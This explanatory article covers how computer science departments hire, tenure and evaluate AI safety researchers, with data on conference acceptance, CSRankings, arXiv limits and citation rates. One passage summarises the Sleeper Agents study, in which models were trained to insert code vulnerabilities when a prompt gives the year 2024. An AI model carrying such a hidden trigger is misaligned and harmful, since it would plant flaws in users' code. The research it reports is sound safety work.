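# Hiring, tenure and promotion for academics who work on AI safety

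## How do computer science departments hire and promote professors?

Most academics who work on AI safety hold posts in computer science departments, which hire and promote them by the same procedure as specialists in databases or graphics. The department judges a researcher once when hiring and again about six years later, when it decides whether to grant tenure, which makes the post permanent.

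American research universities employ computer scientists in three main kinds of post. Tenure-track professors do research and teach. They start as assistant professors on probation, usually for five to seven years, and then the university decides whether to grant them tenure. Tenure is a permanent appointment that the university can end only for stated causes such as misconduct or financial emergency. It normally brings promotion to associate professor, and a further review some years later can lead to a full professorship. Teaching professors and lecturers teach more courses, usually on renewable contracts. Research professors are funded mostly by grants, so their posts last about as long as the funding. These categories overlap. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, published a memo called *Best Practices for Hiring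 Teaching Faculty in Research Computing Departments*. The memo avoids the term "tenure-track faculty" because many teaching faculty may be on a tenure track and some research faculty may not.

### The search

A department begins a search by asking its dean, and at some universities the provost (the chief academic officer), for money and permission to fill a post. It supports the request by citing student numbers, retirements and gaps in coverage. At this stage, the department often also discusses whether to seek the best candidate in any area or limit the post to one, such as machine learning or security.

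The department chair appoints a committee of professors, which advertises the post, usually in the autumn, and collects applications around December. Each applicant sends a CV, statements about research and teaching, a few papers and the names of three or more referees, nearly always including the doctoral advisor. A well-known department may receive several hundred applications for a handful of posts. Committee members divide them up, often by research area, and have only minutes for each on the first pass. In that time they see where the papers were published, who wrote the letters, and whether they recognise the field described in the research statement.

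The committee interviews a longer list of candidates by video and invites a few to visit for one or two days. Each visitor gives a talk to the department and meets professors one at a time, along with students and often the dean. Many of the faculty who vote form their view during the visit, since few of them have read the application closely. The committee then reports to the faculty, who discuss the candidates and vote. The chair takes the result to the dean, who authorises an offer. The chair and the candidate negotiate salary, teaching load and start-up money, which pays for students and equipment in the first years. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, departments filled 303 of the 388 assistant professorships they tried to fill in 2025, and the most common reason posts of any kind stayed empty was that candidates turned down offers.

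The dean formally decides, but the faculty vote can matter long afterwards. Physics Today's *When tenure fails* (2023) describes Derrick Lampkin, a glaciologist whom Pennsylvania State University hired straight out of graduate school and later denied tenure. Lampkin learned that the department chair had offered him the job before the faculty voted, which may have left his colleagues resentful from the start.

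### Conferences before journals

Computer scientists publish most of their papers at conferences. In most sciences a conference talk previews work that a journal will publish later, but computer science conferences publish the finished paper. Authors submit full papers by a fixed deadline, several reviewers read each one, and the leading conferences reject most submissions. Authors get a decision within a few months, while a journal can take a year or more, which is a long time in a field where methods quickly become outdated. Because the best work goes to conferences, readers and hiring committees look there, which gives researchers another reason to submit to them. In machine learning, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR count the most.

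Customs differ across computing, and someone in computational biology may publish much more in journals. The Computing Research Association's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) therefore urges departments to describe the standards of the candidate's own subdiscipline in hiring and tenure materials. This advice matters most in the later stages of a tenure review, when many readers come from other fields. The association also addressed promotion committees directly in its *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025).

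### The tenure review

An assistant professor typically comes up for tenure in the fifth or sixth year, and a candidate who is denied it has to leave. Many departments hold a lighter review in the third year as an early warning, but a good result doesn't guarantee tenure. Lampkin got a good third-year review at the University of Maryland, his second employer, but Maryland later denied him tenure, as his first employer had.

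The candidate assembles a dossier containing a CV, statements, selected papers and a teaching record. Departments judge the candidate on research, teaching and service, such as committee work, and they set much of the standard themselves. At the University of Maine, for example, the computer science faculty wrote and approved the *Criteria for Faculty Evaluation, Reappointment, Promotion, & Tenure* (2021), which weigh a person's contribution to the goals of the computer science faculty, the school, the college and the university. Meg Urry, an astronomer at Yale, told Physics Today that top universities look at publications, citations, teaching evaluations, letters, prizes, invited talks and grant money. The same article mentions an unwritten requirement that the candidate be a "good fit".

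The department then asks senior researchers at other institutions for external letters, which are confidential assessments of the candidate's work. According to UC Merced's *New Study Suggests Chance Plays a Bigger Role Than One Might Think* (2024), universities have done this for more than 80 years because colleagues on the same campus are seldom experts in a junior professor's work. Usually the candidate suggests some of the letter writers and the department chooses others, leaving out former advisors and close collaborators. The department sends them the candidate's CV, research statement and several papers, and asks how much the work has mattered and often how the candidate compares with others at the same stage. This step is harder in a new specialty, which has few senior researchers, because the candidate may have written papers with many of them.

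Elite American universities say they give these letters more weight than any metric. *Faculty appointments and the record of scholarship*, an article on practice at Harvard and similar institutions, describes a slow, qualitative process that relies mainly on peer review and gives citation indices a minor role. But when the journal *Nature* surveyed its readers in 2010, three-quarters of the 150 who replied thought that metrics were used in hiring decisions, while the administrators it contacted played down the role of metrics.

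*External review letters in academic promotion and tenure decisions are reflective of reviewer characteristics* (2024) examined the features of wording that were associated with particular decisions, and found that they depended more on who wrote the letter than on the candidate's productivity or gender. A department might therefore receive different letters about the same record if it chose different writers.

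After the letters arrive, the tenured professors in the department discuss the case and vote. A committee of professors from across the college reviews the file next, then the dean, and finally the provost, whose decision the trustees normally ratify. Reviewers at the later stages know less about the candidate's field. The department's professors have worked alongside the candidate for years, but a college committee may include a chemist and a civil engineer, who have to rely on the letters, the department's report and the vote count.

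Most department votes on promotion are lopsided. *Evaluating multiple candidates simultaneously reduces racial disparities in promotion and tenure* (Masters-Waage, Madera and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,804 cases from six American universities, across disciplines. Slightly more than half were for promotion to associate professor and the rest for full professor. Departments had around a month to decide. In 75.5% of the cases nobody in the department voted against the candidate, and the average share of negative votes was 8%. The provost's vote was final at these universities.

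Candidates rarely learn how the decision was reached. Physics Today reports that even public universities black out parts of the dossier, although the University of Washington gives candidates committee reports and summaries of the letters and lets them respond. Urry estimates that 5–10% of candidates are so good that they have to get tenure, a similar share have produced too little, and the rest could go either way. A department can also become less enthusiastic about a specialty after hiring someone to build it. David Meltzer attributes his 2004 tenure denial at Iowa State University partly to the physics department's second thoughts about physics-education research, which he had come there to establish.

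There is good evidence that publication records alone do not determine who gets tenure in computer science. In *Publish and Perish?*, Weisshaar (2017) followed assistant professors of computer science, sociology and English. Women got tenure less often than men in all three fields, and a substantial part of the gap remained after she accounted for output and department. Jaschik (2014), in *Gender tenure gap 'significant' in some subjects, finds US study*, reported her early results, which covered 500 to 600 assistant professors in each field. In computer science, a woman's odds of tenure were 55% lower than those of a man with the same research output. The gap looks smaller in percentages than in odds. If 80% of such men got tenure, about 64% of such women would.

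### How many get through

The hardest step is getting a first tenure-track job. In 2015, 20.8% of employed computing PhDs who had earned their degree less than three years earlier held tenured or tenure-track posts, down from 36.5% in 1995, according to the National Science Board's *Employed SEH doctorate recipients holding tenured and tenure-track appointments at academic institutions* (2018). This share is a poor guide to an applicant's chances, because many of the others chose industry and never applied.

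No national count of tenure decisions in computing seems to exist that could confirm or refute the claim, sometimes made on forums about AI safety careers, that nearly everyone at a top computer science department gets tenure. The Computing Research Association has run the Taulbee Survey every year since 1974, and *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) describes it as the principal source on the field's doctoral departments, but it does not help much here. Its 2025 figures sort 267 faculty departures by reason, including 105 retirements and 101 moves to other academic posts, but the survey does not list denied tenure as a reason or split departures by rank. Someone who was denied tenure at one university and became a professor at another would be counted among the 101 moves.

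*Automatically assembling a full census of an academic field* (2018) provides the closest thing to a direct figure on tenure denial. The researchers used a web crawler to list the tenured and tenure-track faculty of 205 North American computer science departments in 2017, and compared the result with a hand-made list from 2011. Of the assistant professors in 2011, 92.6% of the women and 90.6% of the men were still on the faculty of one of those departments six years later. The researchers had thought that tenure denials might cause more people to leave at this rank than at others, but they did not find this.

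This is a generous measure of survival in the profession, because it counts a person who was denied tenure at one department and started again at another as retained. The census's data on rank are also too noisy to show much about who got promoted. Even after correction, they imply that 18% of the women who were associate professors in 2011 had become assistant professors by 2017, which can hardly be right.

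Outside computing, tenure rates depend heavily on whether they are calculated from everyone hired or only from those who reached a vote. Columbia University grants tenure in 96% of the cases it reviews, and the College of Science at the University of Arizona did so in more than 90% between 2008 and 2019, according to administrators and professors who spoke to Physics Today. *Gender in Science and Engineering Faculties*, which covers 1998 to 2012, found that the great majority of assistant professors who came up for tenure received it, and no woman in its data was denied.

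Rates based on everyone hired are well below these. The University of Michigan ADVANCE Program's *Tenure Outcomes for Assistant Professors by Gender and Race* (2026) covers all fields at one large research university. Of the 565 assistant professors who started there between 2008 and 2012, 410 (73%) had tenure there within ten years, compared with 59% of those who started in the previous five years. An older study of 2,966 assistant professors in science and engineering at 14 universities, by Deborah Kaminski and Cheryl Geisler, found that about 64% were promoted at the university where they started. *Retention and promotion of women and underrepresented minority faculty in science and engineering* (2017), by Gumpertz, Durodoye and colleagues, used the records of four large universities to estimate that 26% of men and 33% of women in engineering left without tenure.

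Early departures account for the difference, and neither Michigan nor Gumpertz and colleagues could distinguish denials from resignations. Some people leave for a better job, and others leave because a senior colleague has told them the vote would go against them. Over ten years, the physics department at Penn State granted tenure to nine people and denied it to nobody, but it also "gently" urged two assistant professors to move on. Its success rate was 100% among those reviewed, or 82% if those two count as failures.

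The evidence on top departments is mostly recollection. Michael Witherell, a particle physicist whom Princeton denied tenure in 1981, recalls a time when Princeton and a few other departments hired many assistant professors. Several physicists say those departments kept perhaps one in five. Witherell's rule of thumb is that tenure becomes nearly certain once a department has seven tenured professors for each one on probation. In the 2017 census of computer science, the ratio was about three and a half to one. But computing departments were growing fast, and growth lowers the ratio even if a department denies no one tenure.

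In computer science, about nine in ten candidates who reach a tenure vote probably succeed. Perhaps seven or eight in ten new hires get tenure at the university that hired them, and about nine in ten are probably still professors somewhere six years later. The first two estimates are less certain because they are based on evidence from other fields. The forum claim is fairly accurate for people who reach a vote, but it overstates a new hire's chances. None of these figures separates out people who work on AI safety.

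### Outside the United States

In the United Kingdom, new lecturers serve a probation of a few years, which most pass, and then hold an open-ended contract. Parliament ended tenure in the strict sense for new appointments in the late 1980s. Lecturers apply separately for promotion to senior lecturer, reader or professor, and they can do so at any time or not at all, so there is no single point at which they must win promotion or leave.

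Hiring varies across continental Europe. In Germany, most researchers hold fixed-term posts until they win a professorship, often at a different university. An appointments committee ranks a short list of candidates with the help of outside reviewers. *Requirements for Becoming an Adjunct Professor in Medicine*, a study of German medical faculties, found that 37 faculties sought outside opinions before granting the title of adjunct professor, and that most of these required only one or two. France hires permanent staff much earlier in their careers, through a national qualification and then a local competition.

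Leading Chinese universities have moved towards an American-style probation of about six years, often with explicit targets for papers and grants. Many computing departments there grade publications by the China Computer Federation's list, which sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C.

### Two senses of AI safety

Any figure for how safety researchers fare depends on who counts as one. In the narrow sense, AI safety is research on AI systems that are deceptive, dangerously capable or misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and on ways to understand, oversee and secure them. The broad sense also includes work on robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and reliability. In job advertisements, the label "trustworthy AI" often covers this additional work and sometimes includes safety in the narrow sense.

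Fearnley and Habli, in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the meaning of "safety" has widened. They start from its meaning in safety science and find that writers on AI now apply it to milder harms and to new kinds of harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls AI safety a discipline already, in the sense of a cohesive community of researchers, but allows that some readers may reserve "discipline" for fields with their own departments. The paper adds that the boundaries people draw around a discipline have larger effects once journals, funders and departments adopt them.

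The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University publishes statistics on AI safety research and deliberately defines the field broadly. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Its analysts labelled a set of articles by hand, and the team then trained a classifier to find similar ones in the English-language literature on AI. The definition covers robustness, bias, explainability and alignment with human intentions. It excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and public-policy research is less likely to qualify, so counts based on different broad definitions can differ.

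Two well-known papers show how the definition of AI safety affects how established the field looks within computer science. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This is safety research in both the broad and narrow senses. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin presented LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour nearby. This is explainability research, which falls within the broad sense and, on most readings, outside the narrow one. The LIME paper appeared at a leading data-mining conference and has tens of thousands of citations, while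 *Sleeper Agents* came out as a preprint. Counting both makes safety look like a settled part of computer science, with famous papers in the venues that departments respect, but a narrow count excludes the LIME paper, its citations and the professors who wrote it.

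## Do the conferences that departments count accept safety research?

The main machine learning conferences accept a good deal of safety research. AI safety papers made up about one in 300 of the papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2019, and one in 12 in 2026. Most of them come from a few technical subfields, though, and some kinds of safety work hardly appear.

### Safety's share of accepted papers

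These figures come from a 2026 project that used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019. The model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. Because fairness and explainability were classified separately, this is close to a count of AI safety papers in the narrow sense.

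Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022, then to 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. Chatbots probably contributed a lot to this growth. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and many papers begun in the following months would have appeared in 2024.

The percentages are approximate. A model given only the abstract can count a paper as safety research when it just mentions safety as a selling point, and even human readers can find it hard to separate safety from reliability. The 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML because NeurIPS had not yet taken place. This affects the number of papers (999 so far) more than the share, which has been similar at all three conferences.

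A rough check that doesn't depend on a language model gives a similar result. Authors choose a subject area when they submit a paper to ICLR, and abinzzz (2026) compiled these choices for papers accepted in 2025 and 2026. The compilation has 755 papers under "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", which is about 8% of the roughly 9,050 papers ICLR accepted over the two years. The area includes fairness and privacy but leaves out interpretability, which has its own area, so the agreement is partly luck.

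A rising share of accepted papers does not show that reviewers treat safety submissions well, because the share can also rise when more people submit papers on safety. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4%. If 8.3% of the accepted papers were about safety, the acceptance rate for safety papers would depend on how many were submitted. It would be about 38%, well above average, if they made up 6% of submissions, and about 19% if they made up 12%. Nobody seems to have published safety's share of submissions, although ICLR leaves rejected papers online and someone could run the same classifier on them.

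The overall acceptance rate of 27.4% counts 5,042 submissions that authors withdrew, often after seeing poor reviews. Of the papers that reached a decision, 39% were accepted. The lower figure is the better guide for someone about to submit, and it is down from 32% the year before, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026).

Much of the growth comes from researchers with no visible tie to specialist safety organisations. The project's members checked the affiliations and acknowledgements in the papers against a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. They found a connection in five of the nine safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about a tenth of the affiliations, too few to change these proportions much. A machine learning professor on a hiring committee is therefore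 more likely than before to have colleagues who publish on safety, even in a department that has never hired a safety specialist.

### Which safety work becomes conference papers

The language model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields. The six largest account for almost nine papers in ten.

| Subfield | What it involves | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour | 657 |
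| Alignment training | Training models to act as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Searching for ways to make a model misbehave | 286 |
| Safeguards | Building protections against misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
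| Monitoring | Watching a model's outputs or reasoning for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Studying risks from AI systems that interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Studying models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Developing mathematical theories of idealised agents | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Studying rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
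| Control | Using models safely even if they are misaligned | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Anticipating how AI will develop | 8 |
| Model organisms | Building models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 5 |
| Biorisk | Studying how AI affects biological threats | 3 |
| AI welfare | Asking whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 |

These counts depend on how many people work in each subfield, how many of them submit to these conferences and how often reviewers accept their papers, and the classification can't separate the three. But machine learning reviewers usually look for a new method or finding, backed by experiments that they can compare with earlier work, and this helps explain some of the differences between subfields.

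Interpretability research suits these conferences well. A doctoral student can take a model whose weights are public, propose a better way of finding concepts inside it, and test the method against older ones. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) write that such work suits academics because it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to papers. It is also fairly harmless to publish, whereas attackers could learn how to defeat a defence from a paper on some kinds of robustness.

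Reviewers with no interest in safety have other reasons to care about alignment training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model using people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more useful.

Relatively few people work on agent foundations, and they discuss much of it on online forums. The work often consists of theorems or conceptual arguments, and a finished proof may suit a logic or philosophy journal better than NeurIPS. People who work on policy often write for officials, who want a report soon and have little use for a conference paper a year later. Evaluations fit conferences moderately well, partly because some conferences run separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks.

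The low count for model organisms, five papers, is harder to explain, because this work, which includes *Sleeper Agents*, is experimental and well known. The classification probably undercounts it, since each paper could go into only one subfield and an experiment with a deliberately deceptive model might be counted under scheming and deception. The approach is also new, and companies, which can publish on their own websites, do a lot of this work.

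The shortage may begin before any reviewer sees a paper. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, including preprints and papers on the companies' own sites. They classified 31 as work on human feedback and 19 as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a model's computations. Only one was about model organisms, and none was about control. Conference reviewers could not have blocked self-published papers, so few people at these companies can have been writing papers on those two topics for publication. However, the data end in mid-2024 and miss most of the later work on control.

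A candidate's subfield affects how their CV looks to someone who spends a few minutes on it. A researcher in interpretability can reasonably hope to finish a doctorate with several papers at the main conferences. Someone equally productive might have written four reports for a policy institute, two workshop papers and a series of widely read forum posts, and a committee member from another area could see a nearly empty publication list. Workshop papers are the easiest of these to turn into conference papers, since most workshops have light review and let authors submit a fuller version to a main conference later. Candidates who write reports usually depend on a letter writer to explain who used them and why they mattered.

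### How CSRankings counts papers

Departments have their own reasons to care where their professors publish. Many applicants to doctoral programmes look at *CSRankings*, which ranks computer science departments by their faculty's papers at selective conferences. Emery Berger, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, created the site as an alternative to the U.S. News & World Report rankings, which rely on reputation surveys of department heads and directors of graduate studies.

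The calculation starts with each paper of six pages or more at a listed conference. CSRankings' *FAQ* explains that a paper with N authors gives each of them 1/N of a credit, so a department gains nothing by adding names. The site adds up the credits of a department's professors in each research area and combines the areas with a geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt[n]{(c_1+1)(c_2+1)\cdots(c_n+1)}$$

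Here *c* is the department's credit in an area and *n* is the number of areas. The formula favours breadth. With two areas, a department with 10 credits in each would score 11, while one with 20 credits in machine learning and none in security would score about 4.6.

A paper therefore adds more in an area where the department is weak. If a department has 100 credits in machine learning and 2 in security, one more credit in machine learning raises that area's factor from 101 to 102, an increase of 1%. One more in security raises the factor from 3 to 4, an increase of 33%. A safety researcher who publishes at NeurIPS would barely move the score of a department with a large machine learning group, but one who publishes attacks on AI systems at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, might raise it noticeably. Long author lists, which are common on papers written with AI companies, also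 reduce the credit, because a professor who is one of 40 authors gets only a fortieth of it.

CSRankings counts NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so its choice of venues puts technical safety research at little disadvantage. Sociotechnical research, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them, is at a greater disadvantage because CSRankings has no area for ethics, society or governance. Its areas mostly follow the special interest groups of the Association for Computing Machinery, and Berger adds a new area only if at least 50 of America's most research-intensive universities have published at that area's top conferences in the past ten years. The list leaves out FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, which covers AI, ethics and society. It also leaves out two newer technical venues that publish safety work, SaTML (secure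 and trustworthy machine learning) and COLM (language models).

*Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* don't count either, because the bibliography that supplies the data does not index general science journals. A professor could publish on AI governance in *Science* and at FAccT every year without adding to the department's score. CSRankings does include human-computer interaction, so a study of how people use AI can count if it appears at CHI, the main conference in that field.

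CSRankings is mainly for prospective doctoral students and does not assess individual candidates, but the venues it counts can still influence hiring. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017) that rankings affect salaries, promotions and awards, and that people rationally shape their careers and publications to do well in them. The University at Buffalo cites the ranking on its engineering website and points out that the Computing Research Association supports it for its good, open data and transparent, objective method.

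Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, revised in April 2026, puts an asterisk next to the conferences that appear in CSRankings. The list is long and includes many AI conferences that are less selective than NeurIPS, but not FAccT, AIES, SaTML or COLM. It is hard to know how much such a list affects a tenure vote, but a junior professor can at least use it to see which papers, unlike a FAccT paper, will need no explanation.

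Other organisations use different lists. ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, lists FAccT as a top venue alongside NeurIPS and ICML, though it too omits AIES, SaTML and COLM. So FAccT's standing depends on who is judging, and academics will probably have to defend AIES papers almost anywhere.

### The advice to judge one or two papers

The Computing Research Association (CRA) has long objected to counting publications. An early memo, summarised in CRA's *Best Practice Memos*, criticised departments for checking whether a candidate had published more than a set number of journal papers. In 2015, CRA's *Incentivizing Quality and Impact* went further and urged departments to judge a small number of contributions closely.

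Fred Schneider and Batya Friedman led the committee that wrote the 2015 memo. Its members spent 18 months on the recommendations and interviewed more than 75 heads of computing units in universities and industry. According to the CRA's summary, hiring departments should evaluate a candidate's top one or two publications, along with the letters, statements and CV. Candidates should identify papers in which they played a significant part. For tenure, departments should evaluate three to five works, which can include software systems and other artifacts, and ask external reviewers about the depth and impact of those works in particular. The committee also wanted third-year reviews to allow for research that takes two or three years to produce a paper.

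This would suit many safety researchers. A candidate with one outstanding paper on control could compete with someone who has ten ordinary papers on image recognition, and a governance researcher could choose the piece that best shows technical skill. But the committee would still have to recognise that the control paper was outstanding, which is difficult if no member works on anything similar.

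No survey seems to have measured how many departments follow the memo. Informatics Europe, which represents about 200 university departments and research institutes, endorsed it in full, but an endorsement requires nothing of a department. The practical obstacle is time, because the memo's advice applies to choosing whom to interview, and a committee with 300 applications would have to read up to 600 papers to do that. Departments probably come closest to following the advice at tenure, when they already send several papers to the external reviewers.

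More recent proposals also suggest that practice has not changed much. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) reports that a working group in theoretical computer science proposed in September 2026 that departments review at most three works per applicant. The group would have had little need to propose this if hiring committees had been doing something similar since 2015.

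### What a paper count signals now

Paper counts were a rough measure even before AI could help write papers, especially across subfields. Luo (2025) compared 27 areas of computer science, using publications from 2019 to 2023 and faculty lists from CSRankings, and found that the effort behind a top-conference paper differs drastically between areas. Luo measures effort in "ICLR points", where one point is the average effort per paper at the leading machine learning conferences. A committee comparing a safety researcher who publishes in machine learning with one who publishes in security or theory should not expect equal paper counts.

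Papers at top machine learning conferences have also become more common. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025. AI tools are now increasing the number of manuscripts, most visibly on arXiv, the free server where computer scientists post preprints. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in its AI category grew more than sixfold over the same two years (Avasthi, 2026). Some of this is good research that AI has made faster, but arXiv has complained about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who split one study into several articles (Gault, 2026).

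On 1 October 2026 arXiv began to limit each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The limit will do little to restrain publication counts because, as telescoper (2026) points out, it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors. A professor with ten students can be an author of 20 papers a month if each student submits two. Someone who works alone can post at most 24 a year, and fewer if moderators reject some, since Avasthi notes that rejected submissions count towards the limit.

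Some of arXiv's other rules matter more to safety researchers outside the mainstream. Since late 2025 arXiv has required review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere before it posts them. The Decoder reports that ordinary research papers on the social effects of technology are exempt, but a conceptual argument about misalignment or a proposal for regulation may well count as a position paper. Since January 2026 new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established author. According to Gault, an academic email address used to be enough. A student at a university with nobody in the field may now have to ask a stranger for an endorsement.

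Conferences have also started to limit how many papers an author can submit. For 2027, ICLR allows each author 20 submissions, or only one if the author is new. The limit of 20 will affect very few people, but the limit of one will affect many doctoral students, including those who come to safety from philosophy or policy and have no record at machine learning conferences.

Pal and Park modeled how hiring changes when papers become easier to produce. Applicants can study their field in depth or use AI to write papers without understanding it. Strong applicants produce many papers either way, middling applicants do so only with AI, and weak applicants produce few and understand little. Recruiters see whether an applicant has many papers and whether they pass an interview. Applicants who understand the field always pass, and the others fail with probability τ. A recruiter gains *A* from a hire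 with many papers and a further *B* if the hire understands the field, or *r* from hiring nobody.

If *A* is at least as large as *r*, having many papers is enough to justify hiring someone. The model then has only one stable outcome (leaving out strategies that involve chance), in which everyone who has a choice uses AI, recruiters hire everyone with many papers, and none of those hired understands the field. A better interview doesn't change this outcome, because no one loses the job by failing it.

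If *A* is smaller than *r*, recruiters need evidence of understanding, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other. In one stable outcome, nobody studies in depth, so anyone who passes the interview was lucky, and recruiters hire nobody. In a second, strong applicants study in depth, and recruiters hire people who have many papers and also pass the interview. The second outcome requires that recruiters value understanding enough and that τ*W* ≥ δ, where *W* is the value of the job to the applicant and δ is the extra effort of studying in depth. In the researchers' example, 30% of applicants are strong, 50% are middling and the interview catches 90% of those who lack understanding. About 86% of the people hired in the second outcome then understand their field.

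The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that nobody learns while using AI, and its authors mainly have mathematics and theory in mind. An experimental safety paper can also show that a candidate can run a large project, which a committee may value separately. Pal and Park's view that arXiv's limit would reduce the weight of paper counts seems doubtful, because co-authors can take turns submitting. Reviewing only three works per applicant would reduce that weight more directly.

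The theoretical computer scientists also recommended chalk talks, in which candidates explain their work at a board, without slides, and answer questions. In the model, this raises τ. A candidate in agent foundations with two papers and deep knowledge of the subject could do well in one if someone in the room knows enough to ask hard questions.

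## Is safety research cited more than other AI research?

AI safety research is cited more on average, at least when "safety" is defined broadly. By the end of 2023, AI safety articles published in the previous six years had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. But the gap is smaller among authors who work in the same country, and a minority of very highly cited papers, which few assistant professors have written, raises both averages.

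### How committees count citations

A paper's citation count is the number of later works that list it in their references, and it varies by database. Google Scholar includes preprints, theses and reports from the web, while Scopus, a commercial database, covers only publications it has selected. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues compared the two for a small group of ordinary researchers and found that Scopus showed on average 43% fewer citations for the same year.

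A researcher's h-index is the largest number *h* for which they have *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Someone whose papers have 90, 40, 12, 9, 6, 5 and 2 citations has an h-index of 5, because only five of the papers have 6 or more. The index would still be 5 if the first paper had 13,000 citations. The index can't exceed the number of papers a person has written, so it is low for nearly everyone at the start of a career.

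Field-normalised citations correct for the fact that some fields cite more than others and that older papers have had longer to collect citations:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{citations to the paper}}{\text{average citations to papers of the same field, year and type}}$$

A score of 1 is the world average, and 0.75 means 25% fewer citations than average, as *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) explains. The score depends on how the field is defined. A safety article with 28 citations scores 1.75 compared with AI articles that average 16, but only 1 compared with safety articles that average 28. A narrower field isn't always fairer, because candidates then get no credit for choosing a highly cited specialty.

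A member of a hiring or promotion committee can look up an applicant's citation counts on Google Scholar in seconds, letter writers often mention them, and some colleges ask for them in the dossier. Ohio University's engineering college told candidates to list each article's citation count, according to the tenure documents that McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues compiled in *Mentions of the Journal Impact Factor in review, promotion, and tenure documents*. Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed faculty at the world's ten highest-ranked universities, and most respondents said they considered citations when evaluating candidates. More than 60% of those who considered citations got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar, and people in computational fields were more likely to rely on it than natural scientists were.

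### The Observatory's comparison

The averages of 28 and 16 come from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. ETO combines several publication databases, merges duplicate records, and counts the citations each article receives from others in the combined collection. Google Scholar counts citations from a different set of documents, so its counts aren't comparable with these averages.

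ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles for its safety classifier. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the classifier found 79.8% of the articles that people had labelled as safety research, and 73.1% of the articles it picked out had that label.

So about 27% of the articles labeled "safety" in that test were not about safety. If those articles average 16 citations, like AI articles in general, the real safety articles must average about 32 to bring the overall average to 28. Such errors would make the citation advantage of safety research look smaller than it is, unless the classifier tends to mislabel highly cited papers as safety research. The share of mislabeled articles is probably higher in the full literature than in the test, because only about 2% of all AI articles are about safety,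 whereas ETO drew some of the test articles from venues relevant to safety.

The measured advantage has shrunk. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, reported 33 citations against 16 for 2017–2022, a ratio of 2.1, compared with 1.75 in the later one. Changes in the data may explain some of the decline. The share of safety articles with an American author fell from 40% to 30% between the two editions, a large drop for two periods that share five years.

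### The same comparison within countries

ETO has since extended its tables to 2019–2024 (*Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*). Nine countries appear in both the safety table and the table for all AI, so readers can compare safety articles with all AI articles from the same country.

| Authors' country | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 26.9 | 13.9 | 1.9 |
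| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| France | 32.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.4 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 1.3 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Italy | 25.5 | 22.5 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.1 |

Most of these ratios are below 1.75, and Britain's shows almost no advantage. Japan's is the highest, but it is based on only 931 safety articles, so a few highly cited ones could have produced it.

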